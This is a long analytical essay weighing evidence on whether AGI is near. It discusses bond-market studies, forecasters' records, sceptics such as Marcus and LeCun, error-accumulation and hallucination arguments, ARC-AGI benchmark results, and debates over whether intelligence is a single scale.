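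To separate the effect of AI from these other causes, Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when companies released new AI models. Yields fell after the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. According to the simple theory, yields should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth.

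Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases according to whether the median Metaculus forecast for AGI had moved earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. The result held when they left out any one, two or three releases and when they allowed for other economic news, although it was not statistically significant in every test. It is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and investors seem to think that AI matters for the whole economy.

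It is much less clear what investors expect. On the simplest model, the average release lowered expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Either would be an odd response to news that AGI is closer, though investors might have been reassured that AI would be an ordinary technology. Under other explanations, investors could expect faster growth. For example, if the gains from AI go mostly to wealthy people who save a lot, those people may buy more bonds and so push yields down.

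Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that lower yields mean lower hopes for growth. Faster growth would bring in more tax, which would make US government debt safer and its bonds more attractive. Björkegren finds in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell after companies released models they kept control of but rose after they released models anyone could download. The effects may partly cancel out, so strong beliefs about AI could be hard to see in the overall level of interest rates.

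Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the theory itself, on the grounds that economic growth can mean either more of the goods people already have or entirely new ones. Someone who expects to be able to buy an extra twenty healthy years of life in 2040 has a good reason to save for it, which would push interest rates down. Chow and colleagues considered models with new goods and still expected rates to rise, but it is uncertain how people would behave before such a change.

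The interest-rate argument is therefore some evidence against the claim that transformative AI is more likely than not within ten years. It is weak evidence against a probability of 10%, which would still be high enough to worry a government. Investors are also less able to correct a mistake here than in most markets. A fund manager who expects extinction can bet against bonds, but if she is right she will not live to collect the profit, and her clients may leave if the bet loses money in the meantime.

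### The sceptics' own failed forecasts

If past errors count against people who say AGI is near, they should also count against people who underestimated AI. There are now enough of these errors to matter. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI, and researchers have since checked their answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities the forecasters gave to the AI outcomes that occurred. The first three rows are benchmarks.

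| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is a competition for the world's best school mathematicians, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard there in July 2025. Both groups had thought this very unlikely. The experts gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the event favours the experts' view of AI by that likelihood ratio. One cannot simply multiply the ratios for all four rows, because the same progress in language models produced all four results.

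Superforecasters sometimes expect too much change, as both they and the experts did on climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, but more accurate only about AI. Their greater accuracy there may come partly from a general optimism about their own subjects, which happened to suit a fast-moving field.

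Individual sceptics have also made wrong predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had a long record of winning public bets, bet in January 2023 that no AI would earn an A on at least five of six of his university exams by 2029. ChatGPT had just received a D on one of them. GPT-4 got an A on that exam in March 2023, and Caplan lost the bet well before the deadline.

Some believers have done well over the same period. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams, himself a sceptic, thinks it has held up surprisingly well. More than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo anticipated training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on the export of AI chips. He deserves credit for this, but one successful scenario does not show how well believers forecast in general, because many people speculate about the future of technology and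 the scenarios that fail get little attention.

Kokotajlo's more famous scenario, *AI 2027*, has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that progress on the things it could measure was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure it later raised to about 75%. Both results were unfavourable to the forecast. The scenario was published in April 2025 and described AI that could complete year-long software tasks by the end of 2027, 33 months later. At 75% of the predicted pace, this would take 44 months, until the end of 2028. At 65%, it would take about 51 months, until the middle of 2029. These estimates assume a constant pace, whereas the scenario expects AI to speed up its own development. Even a delay of a year or two would put such systems far ahead of a forecast of 2050.

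Forecasters also expected too much of AI on at least one benchmark in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, some people forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to about 90% during the year, but it ended nearer 80%. Flaws in the benchmark may account for part of the shortfall. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

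### From benchmarks to AGI

In the 2022 tournament, people who were more accurate about the near future did not have consistently different views on long-term risks, and the correlation between accuracy and belief was close to zero for every risk. This gives no support to believers who want to use their recent successes in predicting benchmarks as evidence for their forecasts of AGI. However, only 38 questions had answers, and the comparison covered beliefs about catastrophe, not about when AGI will arrive.

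Skill at forecasting benchmark scores also might not carry over to forecasting AGI, because extending the current trend is often enough to forecast next year's scores. The tournament's researchers tried a formula that only extended the trend, and it beat the typical participant. So did one that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A person can therefore build a good record without understanding what drives progress. That record has hardly tested her on the other questions she must answer to forecast AGI: whether the trend will continue for years, whether better scores will lead to better work outside the tests, and whether AI will speed up its own development.

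The same point also weakens the sceptics' case, because it limits what the failures of the 1960s can show. Simon's error concerned a twenty-year forecast about a different technology, so it is weak evidence about whether a two-year extrapolation of METR's trend will succeed. Recent errors seem more relevant to the near-term claim, which concerns the present technology over the next few years. A person who was repeatedly surprised by AI between 2022 and 2026 should suspect that her picture of the technology is wrong and give more weight to the possibility of further surprises than she did in 2022, though she need not adopt the forecasts of whoever surprised her.

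The next results of the tournament will come in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, because both groups thought this outcome very likely. Similarly, each year without AGI slightly supports most confident doubts about it, but its arrival would be far stronger evidence against them than many such years combined would be in their favour.

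## Doubt that language models can get there

Some sceptics doubt the near-term claim because they think that language models lack an ability people use in most intellectual work, and that making the models bigger will not supply it. This argument does not depend on past predictions about AI having been false. Most of the people AAAI surveyed doubted that scaling current approaches would be enough to produce AGI. Even if the sceptics are right, AGI could still arrive soon by another method, and they usually say much less about that possibility.

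### What might be missing

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, the type of program behind language models, do badly on anything too unlike the examples they learned from. In one early experiment he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, which end in 1, it changed the last digit to 0. A child would have understood that the rule was to copy. R&D World reports that Marcus made the same complaint about language models in a talk posted in March 2026.

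Language models are trained on so much text that few problems are wholly unfamiliar to them, so their weakness on unfamiliar problems is easy to miss. It should matter most in research, where the problems are new. But models have found new proofs in mathematics, so the weakness cannot be absolute.

Marcus also thinks that a right answer can mislead people about how it was reached. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus recall that pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. This is little evidence that pigeons can reason about people. They also describe a study in which language models and people rated how reliable news sources were. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the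 models still gave confident ratings. How models reach their answers matters to the near-term claim only if it makes the answers worse, and misplaced confidence does make them worse.

Yann LeCun, who has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, thinks the missing part is a world model, an internal picture of how the world works that lets a person or machine predict what an action will do. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. On 22 November 2026, when Elon Musk greeted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves anywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and no robots that could match an eight-year-old. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence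 Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*.

LeCun supports his view by comparing how much data language models and children take in, according to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese press report. A typical language model learns from about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through her eyes, or roughly 100 terabytes in total. She has therefore taken in more data than the model, and hers came from the physical world. But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. A video of an empty room contains many bytes but little to learn, and children who are born blind grow up intelligent without visual data.

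One reader replied to LeCun's post that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. Another said that self-driving cars, whatever people called them, were already carrying paying passengers and drove better than humans. Neither reply explains why robots are still so far behind children.

It is less clear that AGI needs the abilities the robots lack. Several definitions, including the one LEAP used, cover only non-physical work, so a machine could meet them without being able to drive or load a dishwasher. LeCun also accepts that language models excel at predictable tasks such as coding and mathematics, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). Those are the tasks believers most need AI to do if it is to speed up AI research. His argument is therefore weaker against forecasts about office work and software than against forecasts of machines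 that do everything people do.

Other doubters stress that the models do not learn from experience as they work. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that you cannot just tell a model something and expect it to remember. He expected that fixing this and the models' other shortcomings would take about a decade. Patel had earlier compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and handing written notes to the next beginner, who could not learn to play from them however good they were.

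The comparison suits language models because a company fixes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before releasing it. Anything the model learns later is kept only as text it can reread. Such text might be enough for facts about a client or a computer system, but seems less likely to be enough for skills that people find hard to put into words.

### Whether small errors accumulate

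LeCun has another argument, which he has made in lectures since 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, and every token might be a mistake from which the answer never recovers. If the chance of such a mistake is e at each step, and the steps are independent, then:

probability that n steps are all correct = (1 − e)^n

Some sceptics argue that language models will always break down on long tasks, because improving the accuracy of each step only delays the failure. A model with 99% accuracy per step completes 10 steps without error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

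The formula assumes that nobody ever corrects a mistake. People make mistakes all the time but still finish long projects, because they notice many of the mistakes and go back. A programmer who mistypes a command sees an error message and tries again. Suppose that a model checks every step, notices a fraction c of its mistakes, and repeats those steps until they pass. The chance that a step stays wrong is then:

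e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

If a model gets 1% of steps wrong but catches and corrects 90% of its mistakes, about 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps is still only about 37%. Correction of this kind makes feasible tasks about ten times longer, but the chance of success still falls as tasks get longer.

This version of the argument fits METR's time horizons rather well. If u is the chance that a step goes wrong and is not corrected, a model's success rate falls to 50% at about 0.69/u steps, so halving u doubles the length of task it can complete half the time. If this simple formula holds, the growth in METR's 50% horizon between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview means that uncorrected errors became about 270 times rarer. LeCun is right that success falls as tasks get longer, but the formula sets no limit on how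 rare uncorrected errors can become.

Real errors also don't occur at random. In METR's tests, GPT-5 reliably completed some tasks and reliably failed others of similar length. This suggests it lacked something the failed tasks required, which is closer to Marcus's argument than to LeCun's. A model also has to recognise its mistakes before it can correct them, and a subtle flaw in a legal argument is much harder to recognise than a program crash.

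### Attempts at a proof

Some sceptics think mathematicians have already settled whether language models can match human intelligence. *Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Will Prove in the End* (Ephektikoi, 2026), an opinion piece written with help from AI, cites two papers as showing that language models can never stop making errors. The theorems in both papers are real, but they prove much less than that.

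Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a procedure that gives one answer to every possible question. Using a method of proof called diagonalisation, they list all the models and all the questions, then define a world in which the first model's answer to the first question is false, the second model's answer to the second question is false, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about something in that world. A slightly longer version of the proof constructs a world in which every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

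The proof constructs a world specifically so that the models fail in it. It does not show that they must fail on questions anybody wants to ask, or how often they fail. A model that was wrong only about question 10, question 100, question 1,000 and so on would make infinitely many errors and still be right nearly all the time. The method also works against anything whose answers a computer could reproduce. If a computer could in principle simulate a person's brain, that person must also be wrong about infinitely many questions in some possible world, so the theorem cannot show that machines will remain less intelligent than people.

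Ephektikoi argues that falling error rates do not rebut the theorem, because they may be approaching a floor above the error rate of a good professional. This is possible, but Xu and colleagues do not prove that such a floor exists, and only measurements could show how high it is.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, is more informative about real models. It proves that, apart from some correction terms, a model trained only to predict text will produce false statements at least twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is true. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only by having read them. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, we should expect it to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

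A model can avoid this result by saying that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never states a falsehood if it has a fixed list of answers and says "I don't know" to everything else. They think false statements persist partly because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. If a model's answer has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so developers who train models to score well also train them to guess.

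Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat false statements largely as a problem of training and incentives, which companies can work on, and their theorem is weak support for the claim that the method is a dead end. A model that often answers "I don't know" would make fewer false statements but would not necessarily be more capable.

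Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the far stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that nobody will build human-like intelligence by learning from data in the foreseeable future. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She wants to use these examples to produce a program that behaves like a person at least slightly more often than chance would. They argue that this task is intractable, meaning that no method can always do it in a practical amount of time, unless a standard assumption of computer science is false. As situations get more complex, the time required soon exceeds anything the universe could provide.

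Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about how the examples are distributed. Problems that are intractable in general often have easy special cases. For example, finding the shortest route through many towns is very hard in general but trivial if all the towns lie along one road. Human behaviour is one special case, full of regularities. A proof about it would have to define "human-like" precisely and consider which patterns a particular learning system picks up most easily.

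The objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. Language models already imitate human writing far better than chance, which would be hard to explain if there were no practical way to learn human behaviour. Nobody has shown that human-like intelligence is tractable either, so neither side can currently settle the question by proof.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) directly tested several reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They used four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could increase gradually. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a stopping place, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks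 take 7 and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and stacking blocks. The models had to write out every move.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of middling difficulty, and beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of reasoning, though they had room for longer ones. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. One model made about 100 correct moves on that puzzle but went wrong within about five on a river-crossing puzzle that needed far fewer moves. This fits Marcus's argument, because the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and large river-crossing puzzles are rare.

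Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), naming an AI model as his co-author. He later explained that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but some of its criticisms were sound. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple group counted the models' answers as failures. On the larger Hanoi puzzles, models sometimes stopped because the list of moves was too long to write out. When Lawsen asked them for a short program to print the moves, they wrote it correctly.

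LeCun's formula shows why long lists of moves are a doubtful test of understanding. A solver who knew the rule perfectly but got one move in a thousand wrong would complete a ten-disk puzzle only about 36% of the time, and most people who understand the puzzle would make mistakes more often than that.

The criticisms do not account for all of the Apple group's results. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the group's experiments and let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that the length of the answer mattered less. The models still had trouble at around eight disks, though they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. The Apple group had found a real weakness in the models of early 2025 but overstated how general it was. Its results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which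 are much better at long tasks.

### Chollet's test

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed a series of tests to measure what he thought language models lacked. He distinguishes skill, which a machine can get from enough practice, from intelligence, which he measures by how efficiently the machine learns new skills. He published the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out what turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For instance, if every closed shape in the examples gets filled with yellow, the solver should do the same in a new grid.

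Chollet wanted the puzzles to require little knowledge, so that a machine could not solve them by remembering similar ones. In 2024 he doubted that language models alone would ever solve them. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* records that he preferred to combine neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits the examples. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, solved at least three quarters of the test puzzles that December. Chollet accepted that this took more than memorised skill but thought it was weak evidence of how close the model was to human intelligence.

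ARC-AGI-2 followed, with harder puzzles of the same kind. Leading models scored about 3% on them in May 2025 and about 95% in September 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to *Results*, a table kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple video games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and make a plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people new to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation set this human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles.

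High scores on the grids did not carry over well to the games. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This supports the sceptics, because a system with a general ability to handle new puzzles should have done better on the games. But the scores then rose quickly. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with others from *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), an Infobae column on the dispute over Marcus's claims.

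| Model on ARC-AGI-3 | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 63.9% | 99.1% |

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history of a long game.

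OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this makes such a difference. The harness that ARC Prize used in July discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it uses these settings in its own products.

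The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is more sceptical. It concludes that the software around the model mattered more than how hard the model reasoned, since Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. It also notes that many people, itself included, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two models had used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%.

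The 99.9% is the better measure of whether the system can work out an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize says the Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games and helps a model only by letting it keep more of its own thoughts. A person who forgot everything between moves except a few jotted notes would also play badly, but that would not mean she could not learn. The 62.7% is better for comparing models, and it also shows that Astra was not very good at deciding what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Infobae reports that the best score on that harness reached 81.2% in November, so the models themselves were improving too.

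Astra also learned efficiently, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when it used the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency even after machines could finish the games. But Astra's 99.9% run was much more expensive than human play, at about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

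People can solve every game, but any one person may not solve them all efficiently. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so Astra's score on the standard harness may already exceed an ordinary person's. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different sets of games.

Success on the test is weaker evidence if companies trained their models for it. A forum user called intenex quotes a February 2026 post in which Chollet expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. He warned that the numbers would "go up fast" if large companies targeted it directly. The lack of an ability that engineers can supply in six months was never much of an obstacle. But if a model needs such an effort for every new kind of game, it is acquiring one skill after another, which Chollet set out to distinguish from intelligence. To find out whether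 models need that effort each time, someone would have to test them on a new kind of task before the companies knew about it.

Chollet's position has changed as new results have appeared. In 2025 he argued that the era of simply scaling up models was over, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path*. Later that year, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale training on text "has plateaued on true generalization". His most recent position appears in ARC Prize's September 2026 analysis of Astra, which he reviewed before publication. It describes the model as "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games used to test it have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. This is consistent with his original theory. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to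 learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and a set of small games covers very few skills.

ARC Prize says it will keep designing new tests as models master the old ones. Sceptics can then nearly always point to some test that machines fail, so such a failure is not much evidence that AGI is far away. The time each test lasts is more informative. The first version lasted about five years before a model solved most of it, the second less than a year, and the third about six months if one accepts the Provider Adapter.

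### Models with added tools

Marcus's remedy for the weaknesses of neural networks is neurosymbolic AI, which combines the networks with symbolic programs that follow explicit rules. He now says that companies have quietly adopted it. At the end of March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code that make up the harness of Claude Code, its programming assistant. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line file full of if-then rules and called the discovery a "massive vindication" of what he had said for 25 years.

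Critics replied that Marcus had changed his claim. They argued that he used to call language models the wrong approach, and now counts a model's success as his own whenever it calls an ordinary program. This is not quite fair, because he wrote in a 2018 paper that there was no need to abandon deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and that it should be one tool among many.

Explicit rules help make language models more reliable. In 2024 OpenAI wanted a model always to answer in an exact format. Infobae reports that training alone achieved this 93% of the time, and adding a rule that blocked any other output raised it to 100%. Similarly, a model told never to refund more than $500 will sometimes do so anyway, whereas a limit in the payment program holds every time. Rules may also save energy. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a hybrid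 system that used nearly a hundred times less energy than a purely neural one, though he adds that its makers had built it for a specific purpose.

A small experiment on ARC-AGI-2 also supports combining the two. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13% of the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored about 32% in the current one. This was impressive for the money, but still far below the 95% that large language models reached at much greater expense.

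Much of the improvement has come from the models themselves. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% on a harness that supplied no rules about the games. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says his team deletes instructions and code with each new model because the model no longer needs them. He says nearly everything that remains, apart from the visual interface, deals with security, permissions and automatic checks.

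Language models have also started to build their own symbolic tools. While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented an algebra-like shorthand to record where objects were and what each control did. In a separate trial that let it run its own code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. These were world models of a sort, though only of tiny worlds with fixed rules, and LeCun could reply that a real kitchen is much harder to predict. Although a neural network wrote these programs, Marcus can fairly count them as symbolic AI.

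Marcus may therefore be right that a pure language model would not have been enough, but that gives little support to doubt about timing. The near-term claim is about what machines will do, and it can be true even if they are not pure neural networks. If ordinary software can supply what the models lack, companies can add it in months. Doubt about timing is justified only if these additions are inadequate, and Marcus now says they are. In an interview published on 7 November 2026, he called them "patches" that nobody knows how to apply effectively and said the field had to start again from scratch. This is hard to reconcile with his praise for Claude Code in April, although even then he thought its symbolic part was a mess and only the beginning of what AI needed.

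Karpathy's objection has held up better than most. A harness can save notes and summarise a long history, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much that helps within a single game. But a game is short, and playing it doesn't change the model's weights. A fairer test would be to give a model the same job for six months, then compare its work with that of a fresh copy that had only read its notes. If the two did equally well, the notes would hold everything the model had learned, and the next question would be whether a person with six months' experience had learned more.

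## Doubt that intelligence is one scale, and the test from mathematics

LeCun and Marcus compare machines with people one ability at a time. Anyone who says machines will match or exceed human intelligence has to combine all such comparisons into one overall judgement. Some sceptics think nobody can do that, because abilities do not lie on one scale.

### The missing ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence has many dimensions and that the phrase "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would rank squirrels above people for that.

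Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, complained that forecasts of superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people and then machines. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He continued the argument in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, credits him with calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, and sums up the objection as "Smarter at what?" Riemer and Peter make the same point when they remark that there is no single ladder.

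Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a more political argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term and connect the idea of a general intelligence that one can measure and rank with the history of IQ testing and eugenics. That history is a good reason to examine the idea closely, but the idea could still describe something real.

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* raises a problem with measuring intelligence. Altman once wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that formula, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. This makes sense only if intelligence has a unit and equal steps are equal amounts, which nobody has shown. Geologists rank minerals by which ones scratch which others. Diamond is ranked 10 and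 corundum 9, but the ranking alone does not show how much harder diamond is. Test scores may have the same limitation. If so, it makes no sense to call one model twice as intelligent as another, though one can still say that it does better on every test.

### What the correlations show

Alexander replies that abilities go together in practice. People who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at the others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. He also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor, a model's overall strength, explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on benchmarks as different as grammar and software engineering.

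This is good evidence that one number can rank models against each other, but much weaker evidence of how they compare with people. Among children between four and fourteen, height, vocabulary and running speed all rise together, and a single factor would explain most of the variation because all three depend on age. Height and vocabulary are still different things, and a short adult may know far more words than a tall child. Similarly, newer models tend to have more computing power and data, so most of their scores rise together. People did not develop in that way, so their scores need not follow the same pattern.

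The correlations also cover only what people have tested. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* divides problems into those with clear boundaries and verifiable answers, such as finding a cube root, and vague ones, such as how to live a good life. All intelligence tests consist of the first kind, so repeatedly finding *g* is evidence only about that kind. The essay also claims that the ability to solve one kind is unrelated to the ability to solve the other. It cannot show this, because without a good test for vague problems, it is hard to tell how well any person or machine solves them.

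Alexander's other reply is a joke from a 2017 parody, in which Garfinkel and colleagues argued that machines could never be larger than people because size is not a single quantity either. A snake is longer than a person but lower, and a bubble may have a large surface but hardly any substance. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person, because it is longer, taller, wider and heavier, and nobody has to decide how much each dimension counts. Likewise, a machine that did better than people at every intellectual task would be "more intelligent than people" by any reasonable standard, so Kelly's claim that the phrase has no meaning is too strong.

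Today's models are more like the snake. Alexander accepts this, but expects them to pass people even at their weakest abilities if they keep improving. How long that takes depends on the ability that improves most slowly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model makes five times as many serious mistakes as a person when it plans a large event. It will match the person in about 2.3 years if its mistakes halve every year, but will take about 15 years if they fall by 10% a year, however good it becomes at mathematics. Uneven ability is therefore a reason to doubt that machines will soon be better than people at nearly everything, but not a reason to doubt that they eventually will be.

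### Has AGI already arrived?

The same difficulty lies behind a 2026 dispute in *Nature*, where Chen and colleagues argued that AGI already exists. Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that this argument depends largely on how models perform on benchmarks, and that it counts success on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as evidence of AGI. They define AGI as robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, which they describe as the term's original meaning. They cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who equated intelligence with the ability to achieve goals in many environments.

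Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that a high score can mislead. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, reportedly passed a Turing test by fooling judges who were not experts. They also cite medical studies in which models gave accurate answers even when key information was missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. A model that gives the right diagnosis without seeing the scan must have reached it some other way. Some of their other evidence is weaker, such as an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That estimate is itself a forecast and cannot show what the systems can do.

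Their definition also has a problem. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and being asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. A president achieves a great deal because millions of people accept his authority. By the same definition, a brilliant machine that nobody allowed to sign a contract or open a bank account would count as not very intelligent.

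The dispute is therefore partly about a word, and the label settles less than people expect. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk interviews Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer who has at times argued that something like AGI may already exist. Kaplan still thinks human extinction by AI is about as likely as a landing by hostile aliens.

Believers can state their claim without the word "intelligence". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Such systems need not be general in every sense. Cars replaced horses for nearly all transport, though they cannot jump fences, feed themselves on grass or find their own way home. A machine that was better than people at most economically valuable work would transform the economy even if it remained very bad at some things a child can do.

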